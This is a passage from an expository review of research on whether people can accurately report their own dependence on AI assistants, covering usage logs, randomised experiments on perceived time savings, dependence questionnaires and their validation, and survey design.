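Most donors learned something from records they already had, whatever the exact size of the gap between their reports and their logs. The office worker could do the same by comparing a month of her early requests with a month of recent ones.

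### A survey linked to usage records

The next step is to ask many people about their use and check each answer against that person's log. Anthropic could do this with a survey of Claude users that it launched in April 2026. It linked the answers of about 9,700 respondents to up to 20 sampled sessions per person from May and June.

The published results do not compare people's descriptions of their own use with their sessions. Anthropic used the logs to calculate how often each person handed over whole tasks, then related this to their opinions and expectations. It also compared the share of work that people thought AI *could* do with records of what people in their occupation used Claude for, but this tests beliefs about the technology.

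Of the respondents, 68% said they learned more with AI, and people who handed over more whole tasks were about as likely to say so as everyone else. This might mean that delegation does not reduce learning, or that people who are learning less do not realise it. Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments and that the data do not rule out a loss of skill.

The company could ask users in what share of their sessions they hand over a whole task, and whether that share has risen over the past year. It could then check each user's answers against the same records for that user. None of the studies of AI users described here has checked reports of change over time in this way.

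## Experiments that compare what AI users believe with what is measured

Researchers can use logs to check a user's account of how she uses an assistant, but logs don't show whether the assistant saved her time, whether she would have found the answer alone, or what she would think today if she had never asked. Those questions depend on what would have happened without the assistant. Experimenters can estimate that for a group by randomly choosing which people or tasks get the assistant. If they also ask participants what they believe happened, they can compare those beliefs with the estimates.

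### How much people expect to use AI on small tasks

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 Americans. The experiments used small tasks that people can finish in under five minutes without help, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a misspelled word and writing a short thank-you message.

In the first experiment, 498 people did four tasks each, with a chatbot just below the answer box. They used it on 47% of the tasks. A separate group read the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do each one alone or with AI. They chose AI for 33%. The gap was wider for the easier versions of the tasks, where the second group chose AI for 20% and the first group used it on 38%. For five tasks, including 27 + 56, an average of 2% of people said they would prefer AI, but between 21% and 54% of those who did the tasks used it.

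The experiment measured preferences and behaviour in different people, so it did not measure any individual's error. A gap of 14 points could mean that 14 people in every 100 would use AI after saying they would rather not, while everyone else would do as they said, or that 34 would use it after saying they would rather not and 20 would do the reverse. Yu and colleagues chose separate samples because people who have just stated a preference may try to act consistently with it.

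People's preferences may also differ from their predictions. The office worker may prefer to write her own emails and know that she won't. The researchers counted a single prompt as use, even though some people opened the chatbot only out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had. The comparison also leaves out people's recollection of how often they had used the chatbot, which is what a survey would ask about. Someone who didn't expect to use AI to add two numbers could still remember an hour later that she had.

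### How much time people think it saves

The second experiment asked 600 people to predict how long the tasks would take and how much mental effort they would need. The researchers then timed 1,001 people, whom they had randomly assigned to work alone or with the chatbot. (The two samples shared 307 people, but the researchers did not compare anyone's predictions with their own results.)

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
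|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort (7-point scale) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Effort reported afterwards | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

The measured saving of 7.5 seconds was too small to be statistically reliable, and on the easier versions people took about 10 seconds longer with AI. Writing the request took them an average of 48.7 seconds, even though they copied 41% of requests straight from the instructions. People seem to have overlooked this time. They predicted that help from another participant would save far less time than AI would, only about 11 seconds.

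People were about right on how long the tasks would take them alone, but wrong about how long they would take with AI. They were also about right on how much effort the tasks would take with AI, but expected unaided work to feel harder than it did. The error about effort affects how willing people think they would be to work without the assistant. If the office worker imagines a day of writing her own emails, she may expect it to be more tiring than it would be, and so report *more* dependence than she would show. But the difference was only 0.3 points on a 7-point scale, and these people were thinking about trivial tasks, not a skill they had stopped practising.

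In the third experiment, 592 people first had to do two tasks with AI, two tasks alone, or a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, and those who had started alone used it on 27.7%. Starting alone did not reduce later use compared with starting with the questionnaire, so the difference apparently came from having used AI.

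Using AI did not correct people's beliefs about it. The easy tasks were, on average, quicker to do alone, but people who had started with AI were less likely to agree with this. Asked to explain their choices, both those who used the chatbot and those who worked alone said their method was faster. Random assignment had just shifted how likely they were to choose AI, yet they cited speed, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers cited the quality of the stockings. Beliefs about speed may still have influenced their choices, because starting with AI also changed which method people thought was faster.

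All this happened in one sitting. A person who has just done two tasks the same way may continue out of inertia and be back to normal the next day.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

Most of Yu and colleagues' predictions came from people who had not done the tasks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked people about their own finished work. The researchers, from METR, which tests what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers decided at random whether AI could be used for each task. The tools were those available from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now several generations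 old.

Before the study, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their task times by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Because the study had so few participants, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even if the slowdown was only 2%, the programmers were wrong by more than 20 percentage points. Their belief also hardly changed during the study, although they spent many hours using the tools.

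Researchers in economics and machine learning who knew how the study worked but had not taken part predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. They made the same kind of mistake as the programmers, but a bigger one. This is consistent with the programmers relying on a general theory that AI makes programming faster rather than on their own experience, though they may have adjusted the theory a little for what they had seen.

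Most of the evidence that the programmers were wrong came from their own records of how long each task took, some of which the researchers could check against screen recordings. The programmers also had a fair idea of which tasks would take long, since the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks done with AI allowed and 0.59 for the others. A programmer can remember how long a task took, but to say how much time AI saved, she has to compare that with how long the same task would have taken without AI. She never did the task that way, so Ericsson and Simon would not expect her to find the answer in memory. Some programmers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence either way.

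A survey could use this difference by asking people how long their last report took instead of how much time AI saves them. Researchers would still need a comparison, which random assignment provided in this trial.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. It estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the others, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR doesn't trust these figures. It thinks that programmers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, and that the experiment underestimated the speedup.

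The study ran into trouble because programmers increasingly didn't want to work without AI. More of them declined to join the study, which randomly barred AI from half of each participant's tasks. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that barred AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

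This unwillingness is a form of dependence, and the programmers reported it. They told METR which work they were avoiding and why, and their behaviour matched what they said. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may explain part of the change. Refusing can also be reasonable for someone who has lost no skill. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that they expected to take two hours with AI and twenty without. The experiment does not show how well the people who stayed away could still program.

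It also leaves open whether programmers still overestimate how much AI helps them. The tools may have improved enough to match what programmers believe, but METR has no reliable new measurement to compare with those beliefs.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and distinguished speed from value, because someone might use AI to quickly build an elaborate chart that isn't worth much. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

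One of these questions also asked about the past and the future. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. These workers reported a gradual change, but it's hard to know how accurate their reports are. The first trial found a slowdown around March 2025, though it studied different people and used a different measure. Michael Ross's theory of reconstructed memory also suggests that a respondent who believed AI improves every year would give three rising numbers without remembering anything about March 2025.

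METR looked closely at seven people who had given extremely high answers. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating the gain. The sample may also be unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that the staff knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement and corrected for it. If so, people can report their gains more accurately once they learn how such reports go wrong. But the staff may have corrected too much, or their work may be less suited to AI.

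### Judging one's own ability with AI at hand

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked people to estimate both scores that make up the dependence gap. In their first study, 246 people answered 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT at least once on each. They then estimated how many they had got right and how many they would have got right without ChatGPT.

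Nobody in this study took the test unaided, but an earlier study had given the same problems to 3,543 people without AI. Their average can substitute for the missing unaided score.

| | With ChatGPT | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' estimates | 16.5 | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| Measured scores | 13.0 | 9.5 (other people) | 3.5 |

The study is mostly known for finding that people overestimated their assisted score by about three and a half problems. But they probably overestimated their unaided score too, by about two problems if they were similar to the earlier group. ChatGPT's benefit is the difference between the two scores, so the second error offset only part of the first, and people believed that ChatGPT helped them more than it apparently did. In a survey about dependence, these people would have overstated theirs.

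Different errors could produce the opposite result. If the office worker knows exactly how good her assisted emails are but thinks she can still write as well on her own as she did two years ago, she will understate the gap between her assisted and unassisted writing. Overconfidence about one's work with AI therefore doesn't by itself imply that people underreport dependence.

People also rated their confidence in each answer. It averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Fernandes and colleagues measured how well confidence tracked accuracy using AUC, which was 0.62. This means that, given a correct answer and a wrong answer from the same person, there is a 62% chance that the person was more confident about the correct one, where guessing would give 50%. So people had only a slight sense of when they were wrong.

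Participants with more technical knowledge of AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (correlation 0.21), so there is no reason here to trust their self-assessments more than other people's.

*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a second study, which offered 452 people a bonus for an accurate self-estimate and included a group working without AI. The AI group scored higher and still overestimated its performance. The bonus addresses the possibility that earlier participants had not tried hard to judge themselves because nothing depended on it. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says people usually prompted ChatGPT only once per question and accepted its answer. People who have not worked through a problem themselves have few signs of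 how well they did, such as getting stuck halfway.

*Designing Against Deskilling* found no such overconfidence. On average, its 704 participants predicted lower scores than they got on a six-item final test. People who had AI without any extra feedback or reward underestimated by 0.53 items, and people who had no AI by 0.93, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Participants' confidence in individual answers also tracked whether they were right better than in the law-test study, with an AUC of 0.70 for the AI group. Using AI evidently does not make people overrate themselves in every setting. The two studies' tests differed in length, content and wording, so it's hard to say which difference explains the results.

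### Saying "I don't know"

Saying "I don't know" means reporting a limit to one's own knowledge, so users who are losing track of what they can do alone might say it less often. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which covers five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their language model almost always got wrong, so that relying on it would not help.

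In the first four experiments, people with access to AI could choose whether to consult it on each question. In the last, the AI's answer appeared automatically. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
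|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (answer shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Among people with no money at stake, those with AI answered 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for those without it. People with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some of them must have accepted a wrong answer to a question they could have got right themselves. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake had an average confidence of 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

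It's less clear whether people became less aware of their own ignorance. Suppose a participant has no idea what colour the uniform is, asks the AI, and types in its reply. She no longer answers "I don't know", but she may still be aware that she didn't know the colour herself. The researchers asked how confident she was in her *answer*, and high confidence makes sense if she thinks AI is usually right, since nobody had told her that these questions were chosen to make the AI fail. The experiments did not ask "Would you have known this without the AI?", which would have tested her awareness more directly.

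In experiment 3, people consulted the AI less when money was at stake, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions compared with 5.3, and they got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI affects people's willingness to suspend judgment more than their capacity for it. Even with money at stake, people with AI declined to answer far less often than people without it.

Asking about confidence may have changed the results. In experiment 2, where people rated their confidence on each question, those without AI declined to answer only 17% of the questions, about half the share in the other experiments. The researchers suspect that the ratings encouraged guessing. Adding questions about awareness to an experiment may therefore change what people do.

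Older evidence suggests that people confuse what they know with what they can look up. Marcoccia and colleagues cite 2015 work by Matthew Fisher and others in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. If assistants have the same effect, the office worker could come to think of the assistant's phrases for turning down a client as her own. She would then misjudge her unaided ability even if she remembered every request she had made to the assistant.

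### Opinions that shift while people write

Assistants may also change what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. Everyone then filled in a survey about their attitudes to social media, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant's slant affected both the posts and the writers' survey answers.

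The attitude survey detected the influence even though it relied on self-report. Participants said what they now thought, and the researchers compared groups, so no participant had to notice a change. Ordinary surveys could therefore detect a drift in opinion that every respondent would deny, provided there was a comparable group without the assistant. They could not identify the people whose minds had changed, since someone who praised social media after writing with the favourable assistant might have praised it anyway.

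The shift alone doesn't show that people were unaware of it, because being unaware could mean several things. A writer might not notice that the suggestions all leaned one way. She might notice the lean but think she had resisted it. Or she might realise that her post was more favourable than she intended, yet still believe that her opinion hadn't changed, like the students who misremembered their views on bussing. A researcher would need a separate question for each possibility, worded carefully, since asking "Did you notice that the assistant was biased?" reveals that it was.

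Researchers would also need to compare the answers of people who wrote with a slanted assistant with those of people who wrote with a balanced one. If 20% of each group said the assistant had influenced them, the answers would not show that people in the slanted group were any more aware of being influenced.

Flattery might be harder to notice than a fixed slant, because an assistant that agrees with everybody never contradicts its user. An assistant that always favours social media will eventually contradict a user who dislikes it. Cheng and colleagues' analysis of a flattering chatbot can't settle this, because people's messages don't show whether they knew they were asking it to decide more often.

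### From one session to two years

Remembering how things used to be usually gets harder over time, but these experiments show that forgetting is not the only reason people misjudge AI. The people who took the law test were wrong about a test they had just finished, before they had time to forget it.

More experience with AI might help people judge its effects, since a single session gives them little chance to learn from their mistakes. The best evidence on this comes from the first METR trial, where most of the programmers had already used AI for tens to hundreds of hours and still misjudged how it affected their speed. But they had no feedback on that judgment, because nobody showed them their times with and without AI side by side until the study was over.

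None of these experiments measured whether people notice *growing* dependence. To test that, researchers would have to measure both belief and reality at two times and compare the changes. As with miscounted requests, a constant error would not hide a change, so the experiments would have to show that the error grows with use. In Yu and colleagues' third experiment, two tasks with AI were enough to make people more mistaken about its speed, which hints at such growth, but nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day or what would happen after a thousand tasks.

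Longer experiments will be hard to run because of a recruitment problem METR found. Measuring what the assistant contributes requires some people to work without it, and the most dependent are the least likely to agree. People who become more dependent during a study also become more likely to drop out, so the study will underestimate how common dependence is.

METR hopes to survey the same technical workers again. It could then check whether those who forecast 2.5 times the value for March 2027 report that figure then. It could also ask them again about March 2026, to see whether they still remember a gain of 2 times. Their answers could agree and still be wrong, because they would all rely on the workers' estimates of what they would have done without AI.

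## Questionnaires that ask people whether they depend on AI

Trials like METR's are slow and expensive, so most researchers who study dependence use questionnaires. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of "problematic" AI use, a term that covers over-reliance, addiction and emotional attachment. Almost all relied on surveys, and more than half surveyed university students. In a typical questionnaire, people rate how much they agree with a series of statements, and the researcher adds up the ratings to get a score.

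### What a person has to know to answer

In 2024 Yu, Chen and Yang published the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, based on the psychiatric criteria for internet gaming disorder. The same year, Huang and colleagues turned a smartphone addiction scale into a five-statement AI Dependence Scale. *Generative artificial intelligence dependency* (Goh, 2025) describes a third, the Generative AI Dependency Scale, which Goh developed with Hartanto and Majeed. This scale covers preoccupation with AI, negative consequences of using AI, and withdrawal, meaning distress when AI is unavailable.

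The table paraphrases some statements from the first two scales and shows what a person needs in order to answer truthfully.

| Statement | Scale | What a true answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| I often open a chatbot without having meant to | Problematic ChatGPT Use | Noticing an automatic action |
| AI has made me lose interest in things I used to enjoy | Problematic ChatGPT Use | Remembering a baseline and knowing what caused the change |
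| I rely too much on AI | AI Dependence | Noticing one's reliance and having a standard for "too much" |
| I get anxious or upset when I can't use AI | AI Dependence | Having been without it recently |
| I have tried to spend less time on AI and failed | AI Dependence | Remembering an attempt |

People usually try to cut down on something only if they already think they use it too much. The office worker has not noticed her growing dependence, so she can truthfully disagree with the last statement. She can also disagree that she gets upset without the assistant, because it is almost always available. She can truthfully strongly disagree with all five statements on the AI Dependence Scale and score 5 out of 20, the lowest possible score.

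None of the statements in the table is about whether she could still write a good email alone. Most are about feelings and self-control, so they come closer to measuring how willing she is to go without the assistant than how well she would do without it. Igor Chirikov, who studies higher education at UC Berkeley, told Maya Kapoor of the university's news service that students should ask themselves whether they could do a similar task on their own tomorrow. That question is about ability, but someone who hasn't worked alone for a year can only guess the answer.

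*AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* uses a 22-statement scale. One statement describes asking AI for answers before thinking, which is close to what the office worker does. Another is that the student delegates almost all academic tasks to AI because it does them faster and better. To agree accurately, a student has to be right about both how much she delegates and why.

### What validation establishes

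Researchers usually test a new scale before relying on it. One standard test is internal consistency, the degree to which people who agree with one statement also agree with the others. For a scale with k statements and an average correlation of r between them, it is roughly:

consistency = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

In *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students*, the five-statement scale had an internal consistency of 0.89, which implies an average correlation between statements of about 0.62. The 22-statement scale had a higher consistency, 0.93, although the average correlation between its statements was about 0.38. Adding statements can raise a scale's consistency even if the statements agree with each other less.

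High consistency means the statements have something in common, which might be dependence but might also be people's beliefs about their dependence. If everyone misjudged themselves in the same direction on every statement, the scale would look just as consistent.

Goh's scale also gave stable results when people took it again in a later month (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that people weren't answering at random, but someone with the same mistaken view of herself both times would also give the same answers.

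Researchers also commonly test whether dependence scores correlate with distress. In *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, medical students' dependence scores correlated with stress (0.28), anxiety (0.34) and depression (0.32). These correlations are modest, and part of such a correlation can come from the questionnaire's wording. Someone who is anxious about most things is more likely to agree that she feels anxious without AI, whether or not she needs it. Dagnino and colleagues found one study in which the statements about dependence overlapped substantially with the AI anxiety measure they were being compared with.

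To find out whether a scale agrees with behaviour, researchers need to compare it with something other than self-reports, but they rarely do. Only one of the 37 studies in the review used an observation rubric, and *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* reports that it had no behavioural logs. For similar questionnaires on problematic phone and social media use, Parry and colleagues found that scores were only weakly related to logged use.

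Even if a scale's scores matched logs perfectly, that would show only that the scale measures reliance, not dependence. Goh found that people with higher scores had lower task performance and poorer critical thinking. This is consistent with dependence, but these people may have been weaker at both before they ever used AI.

The name of a scale can also be misleading. Seven of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues examined were meant to measure over-reliance on AI for thinking. Three of them used questions about addiction or compulsive use, two used questions about over-reliance, and two used both. In another study, a single score combined finding it difficult to stop using ChatGPT, regarding it as an intimate friend, and always preferring it for finding information. Someone who regarded ChatGPT as a friend could therefore get the same score as someone who only preferred it for finding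 information.

### The dispute over addiction criteria

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux object to borrowing criteria from addiction because doing so can make ordinary use look like an illness. They see too little evidence that users suffer the harm or loss of functioning that an addiction diagnosis requires.

Signs of withdrawal are harder to interpret in AI users than in gamblers. Restlessness in a gambler who can't gamble is a warning sign because he doesn't need to gamble to get his work done. If an office worker gets upset when her AI assistant goes down an hour before a deadline, she may just be worried about the deadline, as she would be if her email stopped working.

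In *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, students with higher dependence scores were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, an unexpected result that supports the objection. The researchers hypothesize that the scale, which covers topics such as competitive pressure and insecurity without AI, may partly identify students who are actively engaged in their work. They don't claim that dependence protects anyone.

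On the other side, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* reports that users reacted with grief, anger and distress when Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic role-play feature. The researchers compare this reaction to withdrawal. People also grieve when a relationship ends, so this doesn't establish addiction, but some people probably can lose control of their use, and addiction criteria may be a reasonable way to look for them. Dagnino and colleagues object that most scales assume, without testing it, that problematic AI use has the same structure as gambling or gaming.

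This dispute is mainly about people who score too high. The office worker would score too low even if the addiction criteria were perfectly valid, because she isn't preoccupied with the assistant and has never tried to stop using it.

### People who call themselves dependent

Milton and colleagues compared existing scales with what young adults say when asked directly. On every dependence scale, the overall scores of the 74 respondents who called themselves dependent were on the "disagree" side, as were those of the other 216. The table gives median answers to some of the statements, where 1 means "strongly disagree".

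| Statement (paraphrased) | Highest possible answer | Called themselves dependent | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| I become fully absorbed when using AI | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| I always need AI to be available | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| I rely too much on AI | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| I feel uneasy or upset when I can't use AI | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| I have tried to cut down and failed | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| I could not bear to lose access | 5 | 1 | 1 |

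The scales and the self-descriptions partly agree, since people who called themselves dependent gave higher answers to several statements, but the two differ on where dependence begins. Milton and colleagues also dropped overlapping statements and standardised the rating scales, so their result shows only which side of the midpoint people fell on, not how many would have passed a published cut-off.

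People can say that they depend on AI and deny that they rely on it too much without contradicting themselves. The questionnaire had included the example of being "dependent" on glasses to see, and someone who needs glasses doesn't usually think she wears them too much.

The mismatch may arise because the scales miss what people mean by dependence. Respondents wrote about handing over their learning, decisions and emotional problems, and about losing skills and confidence as a result. One said they asked AI for help before thinking about the solution. Another felt almost helpless without a chatbot, despite knowing "logically" that they could learn new things without one. A scale modelled on gaming disorder covers little of this. Some of the other statements came from a scale of emotional dependence on people, but only five of the 74 respondents used chatbots for companionship.

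Alternatively, the self-descriptions may be wrong. Respondents first wrote their own definitions of AI dependence and then said whether they identified with them, so two people with identical habits could give opposite answers. They may also have inferred that they were dependent from how often they used AI. Frequency of use correlated with self-described dependence at 0.53, slightly higher than any statement from the dependence scales. Some accounts describe little besides frequent use. One respondent liked to use AI for a lot of things, such as making plans and checking facts.

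The first reading seems stronger for respondents who described specific things they could no longer do comfortably, because the scales barely cover such things. The second fits those who mainly described frequent use. Milton and colleagues had no logs and did not test anyone without AI, so they couldn't tell the two groups apart. They also had no way to identify people like the office worker, who would have been among the 216 if she had taken part.

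Some users report dependence without being given a scale. In *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students*, one interviewee who asked ChatGPT to write emails didn't know what they would do without it. Others were unsure how much they relied on it. *Large language models in daily life* (2026), which collected written answers from 223 users, found self-doubt and guilt about relying on AI, but many users regarded it as a helpful tool they didn't need. Those users may be right, or some of them may depend on it without having noticed.

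### Hiding what one knows

Users may also knowingly give wrong answers, though Ling, Kale and Imas's student survey is weaker evidence of this than it appears. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% of students said they used AI and 90% said the average student did. The University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?* treats the two figures as estimates of the same quantity. But if 60% of students use AI, the typical student does, so the 90% who said so were right.

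The answers about frequency are harder to explain away. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says the most common answer students gave for themselves was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for their peers was four to five days. But students may have overestimated their peers' use because they notice only the open chat windows. Students also commonly overestimate how much their peers drink.

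The researchers asked 98 other undergraduates to explain the gap. Most thought that students were ashamed to admit using AI, and some mentioned looking lazy or unable to do the work. These explanations show that AI use carries a stigma, but they are theories about other people's answers. Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90%, partly because he has seen ChatGPT open on laptops throughout his classes, though he acknowledges that he has no record of what students did.

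In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) ran a true experiment on whether students conceal cheating, with 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates. They used statement lists that hid individual answers, as Sehgal and colleagues later did with paid research participants. The estimated share of students who had cheated with ChatGPT was almost three times the share who admitted it when asked directly, whereas Sehgal and colleagues found hardly any difference between the two methods. The students had more to fear than the paid participants, since their university could expel repeat offenders and had sent out the survey through its own systems. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that such techniques can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive, so part of the difference could also come from the method.

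Anonymity sometimes seems to be enough to get people to admit their AI use. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), more than a quarter of students admitted in an anonymous survey that they had cheated with AI-generated code, but only one of the 15 invited to an interview agreed. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of shame and guilt among computing students, used student interviewers because the researchers expected participants to be less open with faculty.

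A survey that hides individual answers from the researcher can't reveal what respondents don't know. Chirikov's 2024 survey of more than 95,000 students used this kind of indirect method and found that at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it. He told Kapoor that the figure was conservative, partly because it missed students who didn't recognise that what they had done was not allowed. Imas similarly points out that hiding answers from the researcher doesn't help when people don't want to admit something to themselves.

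Imas expects employees to exaggerate their use, rather than hide it, if their employer encourages AI. To please her manager, the office worker might overstate how much she uses the assistant but still insist that she could manage without it. All these studies concern use or cheating, and none tests whether people hide dependence.

### Asking people who know the user

A colleague has less reason to protect the office worker's self-image. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed that people judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, but less accurately on traits that people strongly want or don't want to have, such as intelligence. Writing for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that people's ratings of their own intelligence and attractiveness were almost unrelated to reality, with some rating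 themselves too high and others too low. People close to them were often more flattering, but still gave higher ratings to those who were smarter or better-looking.

Dependence on AI has both kinds of feature. The office worker knows best whether she feels uneasy without the assistant. But few people want to think of themselves as unable to write an email, so someone else might judge her ability better. Her dependence is also hard to see, though, because her colleagues mostly see finished emails, which are as good as ever. According to a reply to critics of Vazire's model, published by the National Humanities Center (2010), even friends find it hard to detect traits that are both internal and desirable or undesirable, and people who are very close to someone are probably the best judges.

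The bystanders in Milton and colleagues' study had seen more than that. One knew someone who paused in every conversation to look things up with AI. Another described a person who could not communicate with someone without first asking a chatbot what to say. A researcher could check observations like these by asking several of the user's friends whether they had seen the same thing. Other accounts also include the bystander's interpretation. One bystander knew that a parent had asked AI for a daily routine for their children and took this as a sign that the parent was struggling, but the parent may just have wanted a timetable.

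The study did not match bystanders with the people they described, so nobody can check whether those people would have agreed. The bystanders also wrote about people they already considered dependent, which leaves out anyone whose dependence their friends had missed. Some bystanders plainly disapproved, including one who thought dependent users made no effort to learn or think for themselves.

A better test would be to ask a user and two or three people who work closely with her the same concrete questions, then compare their answers with her chat history and something she wrote without AI. Questions about the past would still be hard to answer accurately, because a colleague who has known her for two years has to remember how she used to work, and his idea of normal may have shifted along with hers.

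## Surveys taken once and surveys that follow the same people

A single score from the office worker's dependence questionnaire can't show whether her dependence has grown. Researchers often compare her with other people instead. A cross-sectional survey, which questions each person once, lets them treat heavy users as a preview of what light users will become. A panel study measures the same people several times, so researchers can check whether the light users do become like the heavy users.

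### Why heavy users are a poor preview

Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of AI feel less able to write without it. The assistant may have weakened their writing, or they may have always found writing hard and used the assistant more for that reason.

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a study of 3,533 Japanese adults, shows that the type of comparison can change the result. In the cross-sectional data, asking ChatGPT for advice was linked to greater loneliness and, through it, to lower well-being. The link did not appear in the longitudinal data, which covered six months. The researchers suggest that the effect may be short-lived. Another possibility is that lonely people ask ChatGPT for more advice.

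People also differ in ways unrelated to AI, and these differences can even reverse the pattern. For example, three colleagues might take a writing test without the assistant two years in a row.

| | Requests per day, first year | Test score, first year | Requests per day, second year | Test score, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 5 | 60 | 15 | 55 |
| Clerk | 15 | 70 | 25 | 65 |
| Manager | 25 | 80 | 35 | 75 |

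Each of the three colleagues made ten more requests a day in the second year than in the first, and scored five points lower. But within either year, a colleague who made ten more requests a day than another scored ten points higher. The manager writes all day, so she is both the best writer and the heaviest user. A researcher who tested the three of them only once might therefore conclude that using the assistant improves people's writing.

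The assistant still might not be the cause. Following the same people removes the influence of differences that stay fixed, such as education, but not of things that change along with their use of the assistant. If all three had more work in the second year, they might have asked for more help and also rushed the test.

A cross-sectional survey of users also misses everyone who has stopped using AI. Suppose 100 people start using an assistant, and researchers ask how much they agree, from 1 to 5, that they would struggle without it. Half answer 2 and half answer 4, for an average of 3. Over the next year, 30 of the people who answered 2 stop using the assistant because they don't find it useful. The average among the remaining 70 is (20 × 2 + 50 × 4)/70, or about 3.4. Long-term users now look more dependent than beginners, although nobody's answer has changed. Long-term users could instead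 look less dependent if the people who quit had noticed they were becoming dependent and didn't like it.

### New samples and the same people

Polling organisations repeat their surveys to follow a whole population. Gallup, for example, regularly asks US employees how often they use AI at work. Such surveys are useful for tracking how far AI has spread through the workforce, but much less useful for learning what happens to individual users, because a change in the percentage doesn't show who changed. If the share of employees who use AI every day rose from 20% to 24%, four in every hundred employees might have started using it daily, or ten might have started and six stopped.

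The average can even fall while every existing user relies on AI more. Suppose ten employees each make 10 requests a day. A year later they each make 14, but ten colleagues who make only 4 each have joined them, so the average has dropped from 10 to 9. A panel that followed the original ten would have recorded an increase of 4 requests a day for each.

### What a panel does for self-reports

A panel also makes the office worker's task easier, because each wave, or round of questions, can ask only about the present. In the first year she says that the assistant drafted about 4 of the 20 emails she sent last week. Two years later she says 14 of 20, and the researcher calculates the difference. She doesn't have to remember her baseline, apply a theory about how people change, or even notice that anything has changed.

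A panel survey can't supply knowledge that a user lacks at every wave. Suppose each wave asks how well she would write without the assistant, and each time she answers "as well as I ever did". Comparing her answers will show no change, even if her unaided writing has got worse. Panels should therefore be better at detecting growing reliance than growing dependence.

Researchers also have to ask the same people the same questions each time, which they don't always do. Suh and colleagues found that people with stronger motives for using AI in August 2024, whether to escape problems or to get things done, reported more problematic use a year later. But the researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so these people may already have had the same problems in August 2024. They also changed the question about frequency of use between surveys, and say they could not compare the answers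 over time.

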